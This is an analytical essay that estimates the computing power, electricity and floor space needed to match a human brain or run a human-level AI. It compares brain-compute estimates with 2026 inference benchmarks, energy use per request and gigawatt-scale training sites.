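Simulating a brain could work without anyone understanding intelligence, because a copy of everything that matters in a person's brain should be able to do what the person could do. But it would take a great deal of hardware and data.

The data needed to simulate a human brain are further from being available than the hardware. The post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, which relies on a 2025 review of the field, separates scanning a particular brain, to find which neurons connect and how strongly, from working out how the neurons and connections behave. None of the runs above had either kind of data for a human being. Feng and colleagues left out learning because they thought the evidence too thin to model it across the whole brain, and they acknowledge that the output of such simulations doesn't yet match signals from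 brain scanners. A network with random connections has no knowledge or skills, however large it is, even if Markus Diesmann of the Jülich team is right that "large networks can do qualitatively different things than small ones", as quoted in Futurism's *Computer Brain*.

Much of the simulation's computation may also be unnecessary. Furber pointed out in 2004 that scientists couldn't tell which features of a neuron do the computing and which only keep it alive or are left over from evolution. If we knew which features mattered, we could leave out the rest, and we could replace the neurons with something faster if we knew what they were computing.

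Grace described two extremes in 2015. The brain might rely on simple methods, in which case human-level AI would arrive soon after computers match the brain's computing power. Or it might rely on methods that nobody has discovered, in which case no affordable amount of hardware could make up for not knowing them. She thought the truth probably lay in between. AI companies have since taken an approach that fits neither extreme very well. They train models on large amounts of data to find methods that no one wrote down, and their power needs depend on the size of those models, not on the number of cells in a brain.

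## One brain's worth of computation on today's chips

A computer that doesn't copy the brain's cells still needs enough computing power to match the brain's performance by some other method. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough. One H100 chip runs at that speed and draws about 1.4 kW, including its share of the server and cooling.

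His standard was being able to do any cognitive task a human brain can, such as solving a complex software problem within an hour or reviewing a scientific paper within a week. This is stricter than matching a typical skilled person across most fields, so enough computing power for his standard should also be enough for the looser one.

Carlsmith estimates how much computation would be enough, and the true minimum could be lower. He compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough but not whether a more efficient design could use fewer. He consulted more than 30 experts, but he isn't a neuroscientist, and he warns that those who agreed to talk to him may lean towards low numbers.

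### From synapses to FLOP/s

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer report, Carlsmith (2020) says he put most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which counts the signals that pass between neurons. A brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arriving at synapses each second.

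In the simplest model, the computer handles each arriving spike by adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's running total, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike in case real synapses do something more complicated. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

The computer must also work out whether each neuron fires. He allows between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron for this, which over 10^11 neurons gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, the same range as before. The upper figure would be enough to solve equations for the electrical currents through each cell's membrane, which is more detail than he expects many neuroscientists to think necessary. The sum of the two amounts is at most twice the larger one, a small difference in a range that spans a factor of 10,000.

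Values from the middle of each range give the figure of 10^15. If 3 × 10^14 synapses each receive a spike every three seconds, 10^14 spikes arrive per second, and at 10 FLOP per spike, processing them takes 10^15 FLOP/s.

The corrected figure for Sandberg and Bostrom's spiking neurons, 10^19 FLOP/s, is higher than Carlsmith's mainly because they recalculate every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. Carlsmith counts computation for a connection only when a spike arrives, which on his figures happens at most once a second.

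Learning and signalling by means other than ordinary spikes could both add to the count. Learning changes the strength of synapses, and Carlsmith considers how much computation this takes a major uncertainty. But many of the processes involved are slow, so a computer would need to update them less often. The brain also signals through chemicals that spread between cells, electric fields and the non-neuronal cells called glia. Carlsmith accepts that these may matter to thinking, but doubts that they would raise the total much, because they are slower, less precise, rarer or less clearly useful than spikes.

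### Checks on the count

Carlsmith also tried scaling up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, does the equivalent of 10^9 calculations a second. The whole brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, energy use or number of cells, which gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second. But Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, and it does more. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, and scaling those up gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s.

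The same method applied to image recognition gives lower numbers. EfficientNet-B2, a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, needs 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second, about the speed of human recognition. Carlsmith guessed that properly matching human vision would take 100 times more computation, and that the brain uses 0.01% to 0.1% of its capacity on the task. That gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He calls these guesses "very made-up", and other reasonable choices give anything from 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

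The brain's power use suggests an upper limit on its computation. Landauer's principle sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information, and at body temperature the brain's 20 W is enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. That would allow 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if every FLOP erased just one bit, but only about 10^19 with the way current chips multiply numbers. The limit isn't strict, because a brain need not work in FLOP and a computation can in theory avoid nearly all erasure. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were still confident that the brain's computation falls far below it, and he concluded that there is less than a 10% chance that matching the brain needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

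The table converts his figures at 1.4 kW per H100 and 100 watts per square foot. Current chips would need about half the power.

| FLOP/s | Carlsmith's judgement | H100s | Facility power | Floor space |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | low end of the spike count | 1/100 | 14 W | 0.14 sq ft |
| 10^15 | more likely than not enough | 1 | 1.4 kW | 14 sq ft |
| 10^17 | high end of the spike count | 100 | 140 kW | 1,400 sq ft |
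| 10^21 | under 10% chance of needing more | 1 million | 1.4 GW | 14 million sq ft |

The high end of the spike count, a hundred H100s, would need 13 servers, which take up three or four racks. One NVL72 rack of newer chips has about as much computing power as 180 H100s, so a little over half of one would be enough.

Even hardware delivering 10^21 FLOP/s would draw only a quarter of New York City's average electricity demand, though it would fill five Empire State Buildings. By Carlsmith's estimates, running one copy of a human-level AI is very unlikely to need all of New York's electricity.

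### Byrnes's gaming PC

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks one H100 is more than enough. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (artificial general intelligence), published in 2023, he gave 75% odds that a gaming PC on sale in January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed. That is a much higher bar than matching a typical skilled person. But he assumed that engineers had already spent about three years making the program efficient, so his odds don't apply to the first such system.

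Byrnes started from Carlsmith's spike count and argued for the low end at each step. He thinks 10^14 synapses is a much better figure than 10^15. He traced the higher figure to an unexplained number in a talk and to a calculation that gave every neuron as many synapses as the large cells of the cortex. He prefers a rate of one spike every ten seconds and considers one FLOP per spike enough. This gives 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s.

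He would then divide by perhaps another 100, because a programmer who understood what the neurons were computing wouldn't need to simulate neurons at all. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly, which is far faster than simulating every transistor in a pocket calculator that is multiplying them. In December 2025 he added an example from video games. Reproducing the Super Nintendo console perfectly took a 3 GHz PC, a thousand times the speed of the console's own processor. That is also over 100 times the speed of the 25 MHz PCs that ran the games well enough to play in the 1990s.

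Those programmers knew what the console was for and which details a player would notice. Nobody knows that about the brain, and Byrnes admits that he offers no justification for his factor of 100. His conclusion doesn't depend on it, because without the discount he still gets at most 10^14 FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10^13 he gives for the RTX 4090. Nvidia rates that card at 450 W. In a datacentre, a tenth of an H100 would do the same arithmetic using about 140 W.

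Other forecasters expected human-level AI to need far more computation. When Byrnes wrote, 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus had a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for AI at human parity, measured five years after someone first demonstrated it. That is 300 H100s, or 420 kW. Byrnes thought this estimate was too high by a factor of over 3,000, and suspected that the forecasters were assuming no important improvements in algorithms.

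A program also needs memory to store its knowledge. Byrnes estimated that an adult's knowledge takes up 10 gigabytes or less, which would fit in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. He started from GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and thought it could be compressed to about 100 gigabytes. He guessed that it held 100 times as much vocabulary, grammar and general knowledge as any person, so one person's would take up one gigabyte. If a tenth of the cortex stores that sort of knowledge, the whole cortex stores ten gigabytes. As a check, storing 100 bits a second for 25 years also comes to about ten gigabytes.

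He corrected this in June 2024, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, an American who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Those books would take about three gigabytes as compressed text, and more if Peek also remembered how the pages looked. Byrnes raised his limit to 100 gigabytes but left his odds unchanged, saying he had allowed for such errors. At the new limit, the knowledge would no longer fit on the card he named and would need five of them, or two H100s.

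He also admitted to confusing the knowledge a brain holds with its capacity to hold knowledge. Learning may need a great deal of spare capacity, because a learner has to keep track of many possible explanations, most of them wrong, until the evidence favours one. A model that has finished learning can do without most of that spare capacity, but one that keeps learning while in use might still need it.

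### Cannell's thousand chips

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and computer hardware, largely agrees with Byrnes about the arithmetic. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay about the chips of 2021, he assumes that each synapse handles a spike about every two seconds and that each spike takes up to ten operations. With the 2 × 10^14 synapses he uses elsewhere, this gives 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second. He thinks Carlsmith's range is so wide only because it includes poorly informed estimates.

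Cannell and Byrnes disagree about memory. Cannell counts about 5 bits per synapse, which gives 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, over a thousand times Byrnes's higher figure. He writes that one 2021 graphics chip could do a brain's arithmetic but has less than a thousandth of the memory needed, so the smallest workable system needs about 1,000 chips. Storing 125 terabytes on H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each, would take about 1,600 chips and 2.2 MW.

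But a thousand chips can do the arithmetic of about a thousand brains. Together they can store one set of connections and use it to run 1,000 agents at once, each with its own stream of thought but all with the same skills and knowledge. Cannell estimated that each agent would use 1 kW or less, and so the whole system about 1 MW. The first agent would therefore need a small datacentre, about 10,000 square feet at 100 watts per square foot, and the other 999 would add little to its size.

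Moving the data uses power as well. A graphics chip keeps most of its data in separate memory chips a few centimetres away, while the brain stores each connection's strength in the synapse that uses it. Cannell calculated that reading a brain's worth of connection strengths from three centimetres away takes almost 3 kilojoules. Doing so 100 times a second would use 300 kW, which is impractical for a single agent. If each reading served 1,000 agents, the power would be 300 W per agent, within his estimate of 1 kW.

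Graphics chips also reach their rated speed only on dense grids of numbers, and a grid of the brain's connections would be mostly zeros. In an exchange with Byrnes, Cannell argued that a chip would either do a lot of useless arithmetic on those zeros or spend its time waiting for memory. If each of 10^14 spikes a second required fetching one byte, one agent would need to read 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090 can read about 10^12, so the agent would need about 100 cards.

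Byrnes replied that a mind doesn't consult everything it knows at every moment. Someone may look at a painting without noticing that it resembles a drawing from their schooldays, then see the likeness when a friend mentions the drawing. A computer could likewise leave most of its stored knowledge unread at any given moment. He also pointed out that the card could read ten gigabytes 100 times a second. At his corrected limit of 100 gigabytes, the rate falls to ten times a second.

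He also doubted Cannell's suggestion that the brain uses so much storage to save arithmetic. A tenth of the cortex, working at 10^13 FLOP/s for the third of a second that a thought might take, does about 3 × 10^12 FLOP. He estimated that GPT-3 needs a tenth as much, 3 × 10^11 FLOP, for a comparable step, including learning from it. But that figure covers only calculating the output. Learning roughly triples the computation, so GPT-3's advantage is closer to threefold. The comparison also assumes that one GPT-3 step is equivalent to one human thought.

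This part of the dispute depends on whether an AI needs as much storage as the brain or only as much useful knowledge. Byrnes listed being wrong about this among his main doubts, and said the AI could then need 10 to 100 terabytes. That would take 125 to 1,250 H100s and 175 kW to 1.75 MW of power, so his worst case for memory comes close to Cannell's estimate. He also lowered his odds somewhat after reading Cannell's comments on a draft.

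### Counting messages instead of arithmetic

Moving data can be slower and more expensive than doing arithmetic on it, so AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates the brain's performance from its communication. It uses a supercomputer test in which the machine searches a huge random network by following links from point to point. The score is the number of links followed per second, or traversed edges per second (TEPS). In the brain, a spike crossing a synapse counts as one traversed edge. With 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, the brain scores between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

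Sequoia, the supercomputer IBM used for its simulation, held the record at the time with 2.3 × 10^13 traversed edges per second. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, therefore estimated that the brain is one to thirty times as powerful as Sequoia. Sequoia drew 7.9 MW, so matching the brain would take 8 to 240 MW. At the density of Livermore's machine room, a 240 MW system would fill about 380,000 square feet, a seventh of the Empire State Building. Renting enough capacity to match the brain in 2015 would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

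AI Impacts estimates the brain's TEPS with the same calculation as Carlsmith, synapses times firing rate, and gets nearly the same result, although it presents its method as fairly independent of estimates based on computation. The final figure is larger because of how TEPS are converted to FLOP/s. Carlsmith assumes 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike. The supercomputers that AI Impacts compared had 500 to 600 FLOP/s of arithmetic capacity for each TEPS, much of which sits idle during a search while the machine waits for data. At that rate, the brain needs 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, or 10 to 300 H100s.

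That conversion overstates the performance of modern chips, whose arithmetic has improved faster than their access to memory. A better guide is a run of this test that Nvidia reported in late 2025, in which 8,192 H100s reached about 4.1 × 10^14 TEPS. At that rate per chip, matching the brain's range would take 360 to 12,800 H100s, drawing 0.5 to 18 MW. The low end is close to Cannell's estimate of a megawatt, and both estimates are high for the same reason.

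The test probably overstates the difficulty, because its network is random and so about as hard as possible to search, while many of the brain's connections are short. It may understate the difficulty if the exact timing of a spike carries information, although AI Impacts expected that to change the result by less than a factor of two. An AI that worked differently from the brain might also need to send far fewer messages. In a rough comparison of communication, Paul Christiano, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged the brain to be no better than a single Nvidia V100, a 2017 chip that does about 10^14 FLOP/s. The two comparisons differ by a factor of up to several thousand, so estimates based on communication aren't yet any firmer than those based on arithmetic.

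### What the counts may miss

These estimates all assume that spikes do most of the brain's computing. Some researchers think each neuron computes far more than its spikes suggest. One group trained a neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and at the rate of arithmetic it needed, imitating a whole brain this way might take 10^21 FLOP/s. That figure may mostly reflect the method, since an inefficient imitation can need any amount of arithmetic. Carlsmith found the arguments for lower numbers stronger overall.

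Nobody can yet check such an estimate on a simpler animal. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith notes that nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Better data might not be enough. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502, a simple 1970s microprocessor. Although they could observe and change anything in it, the methods revealed interesting patterns but not how the chip processed information.

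The bigger problem, as Carlsmith says, is that a computer with the brain's computing power is no use without the right program. Training that program usually takes much more computation than running it. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more.

Byrnes points out that the ratio is much smaller for people, since raising a child to be a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times the computation of one year of the engineer's work. He contrasts this with a claim by Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky that the ratio for AI might be several hundred million. If one copy needs one H100, a year-long training run would need 20 chips and 28 kW at the human ratio. At a ratio of 300 million, it would need 300 million chips and 420 GW, over 70 times New York City's average demand. Grok 4's training was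 between the two, equivalent to running about 16,000 H100s at full speed for a year, which would take 22 MW.

A 20-year-old has lived for about 630 million seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central figure for the brain, that makes 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which the 16,000 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B could do in a little over a day. Llama's training took over 60 times as much, and the model still couldn't do everything a capable 20-year-old can. If Carlsmith's figure is right, people learn far more from each FLOP than Llama did, and better training methods could greatly reduce the computation needed for human-level AI. If the brain does 10^17 FLOP/s, a person has used more computation by the age of 20 than Llama's whole training run, and better methods would explain less of the difference in ability.

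## Running a 2026 frontier model: chips, racks and watts per copy

Engineers who know a model's size can count its arithmetic directly instead of inferring it from the brain. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the sizes of their best models secret, but the French company Mistral publishes its own. Mistral Large 4, launched in October 2026, has one trillion parameters (the numbers set during training, also called weights). Mistral released the weights later that month, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model.

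Mistral Large 4 selects a small part of its weights to process each token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 sub-networks called experts, and each step uses four of them plus a fifth that every token shares. This design is called a mixture of experts. Mistral's launch post gives 49 billion active parameters per token, while news.at gives 52 billion, citing the model's documentation. Using one figure instead of the other changes the results by only 6%.

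### The smallest machine that can hold it

A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which has to fit in the chips' fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs 13 chips, which takes two servers. The newer B200 has 180 gigabytes, so six are enough.

Rounding most of the weights to half a byte shrinks the model further but makes it somewhat less precise. In *Mistral Large 4*, an article for the French site Mac4Ever, Lautier reports that this version takes up about 610 gigabytes and that Mistral asks for four B200s or B300s to run it. At about 1.4 kW per chip and a PUE of 1.2, the four chips needed for even one copy draw 6.7 kW, as much as 340 human brains.

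### How little arithmetic one copy needs

Producing a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, one to multiply and one to add. For Mistral Large 4 that is 9.8 × 10^10 FLOP. A copy writing 50 tokens (about 37 words) a second therefore needs 4.9 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is half a percent of an H100. Its share of the power would be 7 W on H100s and about 3.4 W on the newer Blackwell chips.

That is half the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range for the brain and about 1/200 of his central estimate. A real machine needs far more, because of memory more than arithmetic.

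### Batching

A server with eight B200s can read about 64 terabytes a second from memory. It takes about 0.4 milliseconds to fetch the active weights for one token and about 5 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so a server running a single copy would spend nearly 99% of its time waiting for data.

Batching reduces the waiting, much as Cannell's 1,000 agents shared each reading of their connections. The server fetches a set of weights once and uses it on tokens from many copies before fetching the next set. This is harder with a mixture of experts, because each token uses only four of the 128 experts. An average expert therefore processes one token in 32, and the batch has to be about 32 times larger to get the same saving.

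With a large enough batch, the chips' arithmetic speed limits throughput. Eight B200s do about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which would be enough for 200,000 tokens a second, or 4,000 copies at 50 tokens a second each.

But each copy also needs its own memory. As a model reads, it stores a record of every token so far, called the KV cache, which it uses to write each new one. The cache's size depends on the design, from about 70 kilobytes per token in DeepSeek-V3 to about 500 in Llama 3.1 405B. The server has 1,440 gigabytes of fast memory, and the compressed weights leave 830 free. If the cache takes 100 kilobytes per token and 4,000 copies share that space, each has room for about 2,000 tokens, enough for a short chat.

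An agent, a copy that works through a long task by running programs, reading the results and deciding what to do next, needs far more memory. Nvidia (2026) examined 230 recorded agent sessions and found that the median context, all the text the model must process, grew from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. At 200,000 tokens a copy needs 20 gigabytes, so the server has room for 41 copies instead of 4,000. Each copy's share of the power, including cooling, rises from 3.4 W to about 330 W.

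Operators can work around this. Copies that start from the same instructions can share one record of them, and while an agent waits for a program to finish, the server can move that agent's record into slower memory. Both methods matter a lot because agents constantly reread the same text. In *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), a test of AI hardware built from long coding sessions, more than 95% of the text the models had to read was already in storage.

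Batching also slows each copy down. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) compares two results for Vera Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. With 1,536 requests at once, the machine generated 48,929 tokens a second, or 31.9 per request. With five requests it generated 804, or 160.9 per request. The larger batch produced 61 times as many tokens, but a tenth of its users waited more than nine seconds for the first token, compared with a fifth of a second for the smaller batch. If the hardware drew 100 kW in both cases, which is about right for a similar Vera Rubin run, each copy's share was 65 W in the larger batch and 20 kW in the smaller one. Any figure for watts per copy therefore depends on how fast each copy runs.

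### What real machines achieve

Nvidia's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language table, lists results from MLPerf, a set of standard tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. On DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips generated 486,141 tokens a second. That is 20% of the 2.4 million that the chips' arithmetic speed would theoretically allow. A server with eight B200 chips reached 22% of its theoretical maximum. If the rack draws 100 kW, a copy generating 50 tokens a second would use 12 W including cooling, which is less than a human brain uses.

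The same rack did much worse with Llama 3.1 405B, generating 15,462 tokens a second, 7% of the theoretical figure. Llama is not a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token. Its test also has the model read long documents before it answers, and the score doesn't count the tokens it reads.

Agents are more demanding still. Nvidia reports results for Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on MLPerf Endpoints, a newer test that replays coding and office work. Kimi K3 is a reasonable stand-in for Mistral Large 4, since the two score 17.3% and 19.7% on a coding test that Mistral cites, though their sizes may differ. A system of 48 GB300s, the later Blackwell chips, ran 48 copies at an average of 56 tokens a second and drew 60 kW. A system of 32 Vera Rubin chips ran 1,024 copies at 50 tokens a second and drew about 101 kW. MLCommons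 has verified the first result, but the second was still provisional when Nvidia published it.

The table shows the four results per megawatt of hardware power. The last column adds cooling at a PUE of 1.2 and, for the first two rows, is based on 50 tokens a second per copy.

| Test | Hardware | Tokens/s per MW | Facility power per copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, answering questions | 72 GB200 | 4.9 million | 12 W |
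| Llama 3.1 405B, long documents | 72 GB200 | 155,000 | 390 W |
| Kimi K3, agent work | 48 GB300 | 37,000 | 1,500 W |
| Kimi K3, agent work | 32 Vera Rubin | 410,000 | 120 W |

The last two rows differ by more than the chips themselves should explain. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) describes an Epoch AI index that compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as their FLOP/s. On this index, a Vera Rubin chip should do about 2.2 times as much agent work as a GB300, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In Nvidia's results, each Vera Rubin chip ran 32 copies and each GB300 ran one.

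The minimum speed probably explains much of this. Nvidia compared the two systems at 50 tokens a second per user, which the GB300s may have managed only with very small batches. SemiAnalysis, the research firm behind AgentX, found a much smaller gap when each system ran at its best setting. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Rises Premarket* reports the firm's estimate that Vera Rubin would generate 39% more revenue per gigawatt than the strongest GB300 set-up, but at 170 tokens a second would do up to 67 times as much work per dollar. If Li's ratio is right, a GB300 could run about 15 copies, at around 100 W each with cooling. But the same Russian report says that GB300s running Kimi K3 reached only about half the speed Li's index predicted, so a couple of hundred watts per copy is more realistic.

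Nvidia's headline figures need the same caution. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), a post on the company's blog, claims that Vera Rubin does up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as GB300 with another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed that result. In the MLPerf runs, the advantage was about 11 times.

Prices give a rough check from outside the chip industry. Lautier reports that Mistral charges $2.10 for a million tokens of output. If electricity costs 8 cents a kilowatt-hour and makes up a tenth of the cost of running the model, that price pays for 2.6 kWh per million tokens, or about 470 W for a copy writing 50 tokens a second. This estimate could be several times too high or too low, because customers also pay for the text the model reads and Mistral may sell at a loss. Still, it falls between the two agent results.

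A fair central estimate for an agent running at 50 tokens a second is about 120 W on the newest racks, and a cautious upper estimate is 1.5 kW on the previous generation. Both are far above the 3.4 W calculated from the arithmetic alone.

### The rack in watts and square feet

Based on the power per chip in Nvidia's results, a full rack of 72 GB300s would draw 90 kW and a full Vera Rubin rack about 227 kW, or 108 kW and 272 kW with cooling. At 100 watts per square foot, the GB300 rack needs about 1,100 square feet of building and the Vera Rubin rack about 2,700, about a thousandth of the Empire State Building's floor space.

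The Vera Rubin rack would run about 2,300 agents at once, so each would take up 1.2 square feet, about the area of two sheets of office paper. On GB300s, using the cautious figure, each would take up 15 square feet.

### Energy per request

Most public figures for the energy AI uses are per request. In August 2025 Google reported that the median text request to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, enough to run a 1,000-watt heater for less than a second. That included ordinary processors, idle backup machines and cooling, while the active AI chips alone used 0.10 watt-hours. Two months earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't say how the company had measured it.

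These numbers fit the benchmarks fairly well. The Vera Rubin run used about 2.9 joules per token, including cooling, so 0.24 watt-hours would be enough for about 300 tokens, or a reply of about 220 words.

Reasoning models use much more energy because they write out their working before they answer. At the same energy per token, 5,000 tokens of working would take about 4 watt-hours, 17 times the median Gemini request. Koparkar cites data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, showing that agent work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. Much of that is text the server has already stored, so energy use may rise by less than 15 times.

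For long tasks, it is simpler to calculate energy by multiplying power by time. An agent that works for an hour at 120 W uses 120 watt-hours, as much as 500 median Gemini requests. On GB300s, at the cautious figure of 1.5 kW, it would use 1.5 kWh, about what a 1 kW heater uses in an hour and a half. A company's small reported average per request may therefore reflect mostly short chats, and it will mislead anyone who uses it to estimate the power needs of a digital workforce.

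Better training can also cut the energy per task without new chips. Mistral says three weeks of extra training raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a command-line terminal, from 28% to 41% and cut the tokens it wrote by 30%. Mistral also says the model uses 47% fewer tokens per coding task than GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model with almost the same score.

### Is 120 watts more than a brain?

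An agent on the newest racks uses as much power as six brains, and one on GB300s uses as much as 75. The comparison is misleading in several ways, some of which favour the brain and others the AI.

An agent writing 37 words a second is about 15 times faster than a person speaking. If it ran at the speed of speech, with many more copies sharing the machine, each copy would use about 8 W on Vera Rubin and 100 W on GB300s. DeepSeek-R1, on the question-answering test, would use less than one watt. But an agent that writes as fast as a person speaks doesn't necessarily think as fast as a person. It may write thousands of words of working on a problem that a person solves at a glance, and people do a good deal of thinking without words.

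A brain uses about 20 W all day, so someone who works eight hours uses 60 Wh of brain energy per hour worked. The whole body uses about 100 W, or 300 Wh per hour worked. An AI agent needs power only while it works, although its owner will want to keep the chips busy with other jobs.

The fairest comparison is energy per finished task of equal quality. An agent on Vera Rubin that takes ten minutes to do an hour of a person's work uses 20 watt-hours, the same as the person's brain uses in that hour. If the agent takes the full hour, it uses six times as much. The comparison doesn't apply if the agent's work is wrong and someone has to redo it.

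### Whether these models count as human-level

The obvious objection is that we shouldn't use Mistral Large 4 to estimate the power draw of a human-level AI unless that model is human-level itself.

Mistral's own results don't show that Mistral Large 4 is human-level. It scored 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether the maintainers of a software project would accept the model's changes. That was the highest score among the open-weight models Mistral compared, but a programmer who had four out of five changes rejected would soon lose the job. However, the people who write these tests pick hard problems, and plenty of competent programmers might do no better. Mistral Large 4 is also not the strongest model available. In blind comparisons of code, graders preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to it 78% of the time.

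Quilici and colleagues report that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April 2026. This shows that agents are useful, but not that they match a skilled person across most fields, and most of the evidence comes from programming.

The economist Tyler Cowen declared in April 2025 that OpenAI's o3 was already artificial general intelligence, but the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued two months later that such models couldn't replace most employees because they don't learn on the job. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Patel's point still matters for electricity use. An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so whatever it learns about a task has to fit in its context, which for Mistral Large 4 is at most a million tokens.

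If a human-level AI had to learn by changing its weights, batching would be less effective, because thousands of copies can share one machine only if they all use the same weights. A copy that had changed all of its weights would need its own four chips and 6.7 kW, over 50 times the power an agent uses on the newest racks. Storing a small set of changes for each copy would take much less hardware and power, but nobody knows yet whether small changes would be enough.

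### If the model had to be larger

A human-level model might also be bigger. The table scales up Mistral Large 4, with the active part growing in proportion and one byte per weight. The third column gives the number of GB300s needed to read all the weights 50 times a second, at 8 terabytes a second each. A large batch needs at least this many. The fourth column gives their power at 1.5 kW per chip, and the last column scales the Vera Rubin result.

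| Size | Weights | GB300s needed | Power of smallest machine | Power per copy, full machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 1 TB | 7 | 10 kW | 120 W |
| 10 trillion | 10 TB | 63 | 95 kW | 1.2 kW |
| 100 trillion | 100 TB | 625 | 940 kW | 12 kW |

A model ten times larger would fit in a single rack. One a hundred times larger would need nine racks to run at all, drawing nearly a megawatt and taking up about 9,400 square feet of building. With many copies sharing those racks, each would use about as much power as ten homes. Each copy would still perform only 4.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about half of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain.

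The real numbers could be lower. Designers can add experts without using more of them per token, which adds memory but hardly any arithmetic, and storing each weight in half a byte would halve the number of chips. The numbers could also be higher, because a model spread over nine racks has to send data between racks over links much slower than those inside a rack. Even if the slower links and the older chips together raised the power per copy a hundredfold, to 1.2 MW, one copy would draw about a seventh of what the Empire State Building uses now.

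## Sites that train frontier models: Abilene, New Carlisle and Colossus 2

A few racks can run a current model, but training one takes far more chips at once, so AI companies have built sites of about a gigawatt. In early November 2026, three American sites led Epoch AI's ranking by IT power. New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, came first at about 1,037 MW and uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips. Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, came second at 946 MW. It belongs to SpaceXAI (xAI before it merged with SpaceX), and Anthropic and the coding company Cursor use it too. Stargate Abilene, in Texas, came third at 824 MW, with chips that Oracle owns and OpenAI uses.

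Colossus 2 soon overtook New Carlisle. A later edition of Epoch AI's list has Colossus 2 at 1,246 MW, with Abilene still third.

A site with more electrical power can have less computing power. New Carlisle had the equivalent of 818,000 H100s in November, fewer than Abilene's 1,019,000, because its Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Abilene's Nvidia Blackwell chips.

### How to measure a datacentre from above

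None of the three owners publishes a running total of its site's power, so Epoch AI estimates it in one of two ways, described in its *Methodology*. The better way starts by calculating IT power, which is the number of chips times the server power per chip, times 1.14 for other computing equipment.

SpaceX gave chip counts for Colossus 2 in the filing for its stock-market listing. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, the filing describes a first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia processors drawing 210 MW and a second of 110,000 drawing 220 MW. An expansion adds at least 220,000 more and over 400 MW. The total is at least 440,000 chips and 830 MW, and multiplying 830 MW by 1.14 gives the 946 MW in the November ranking.

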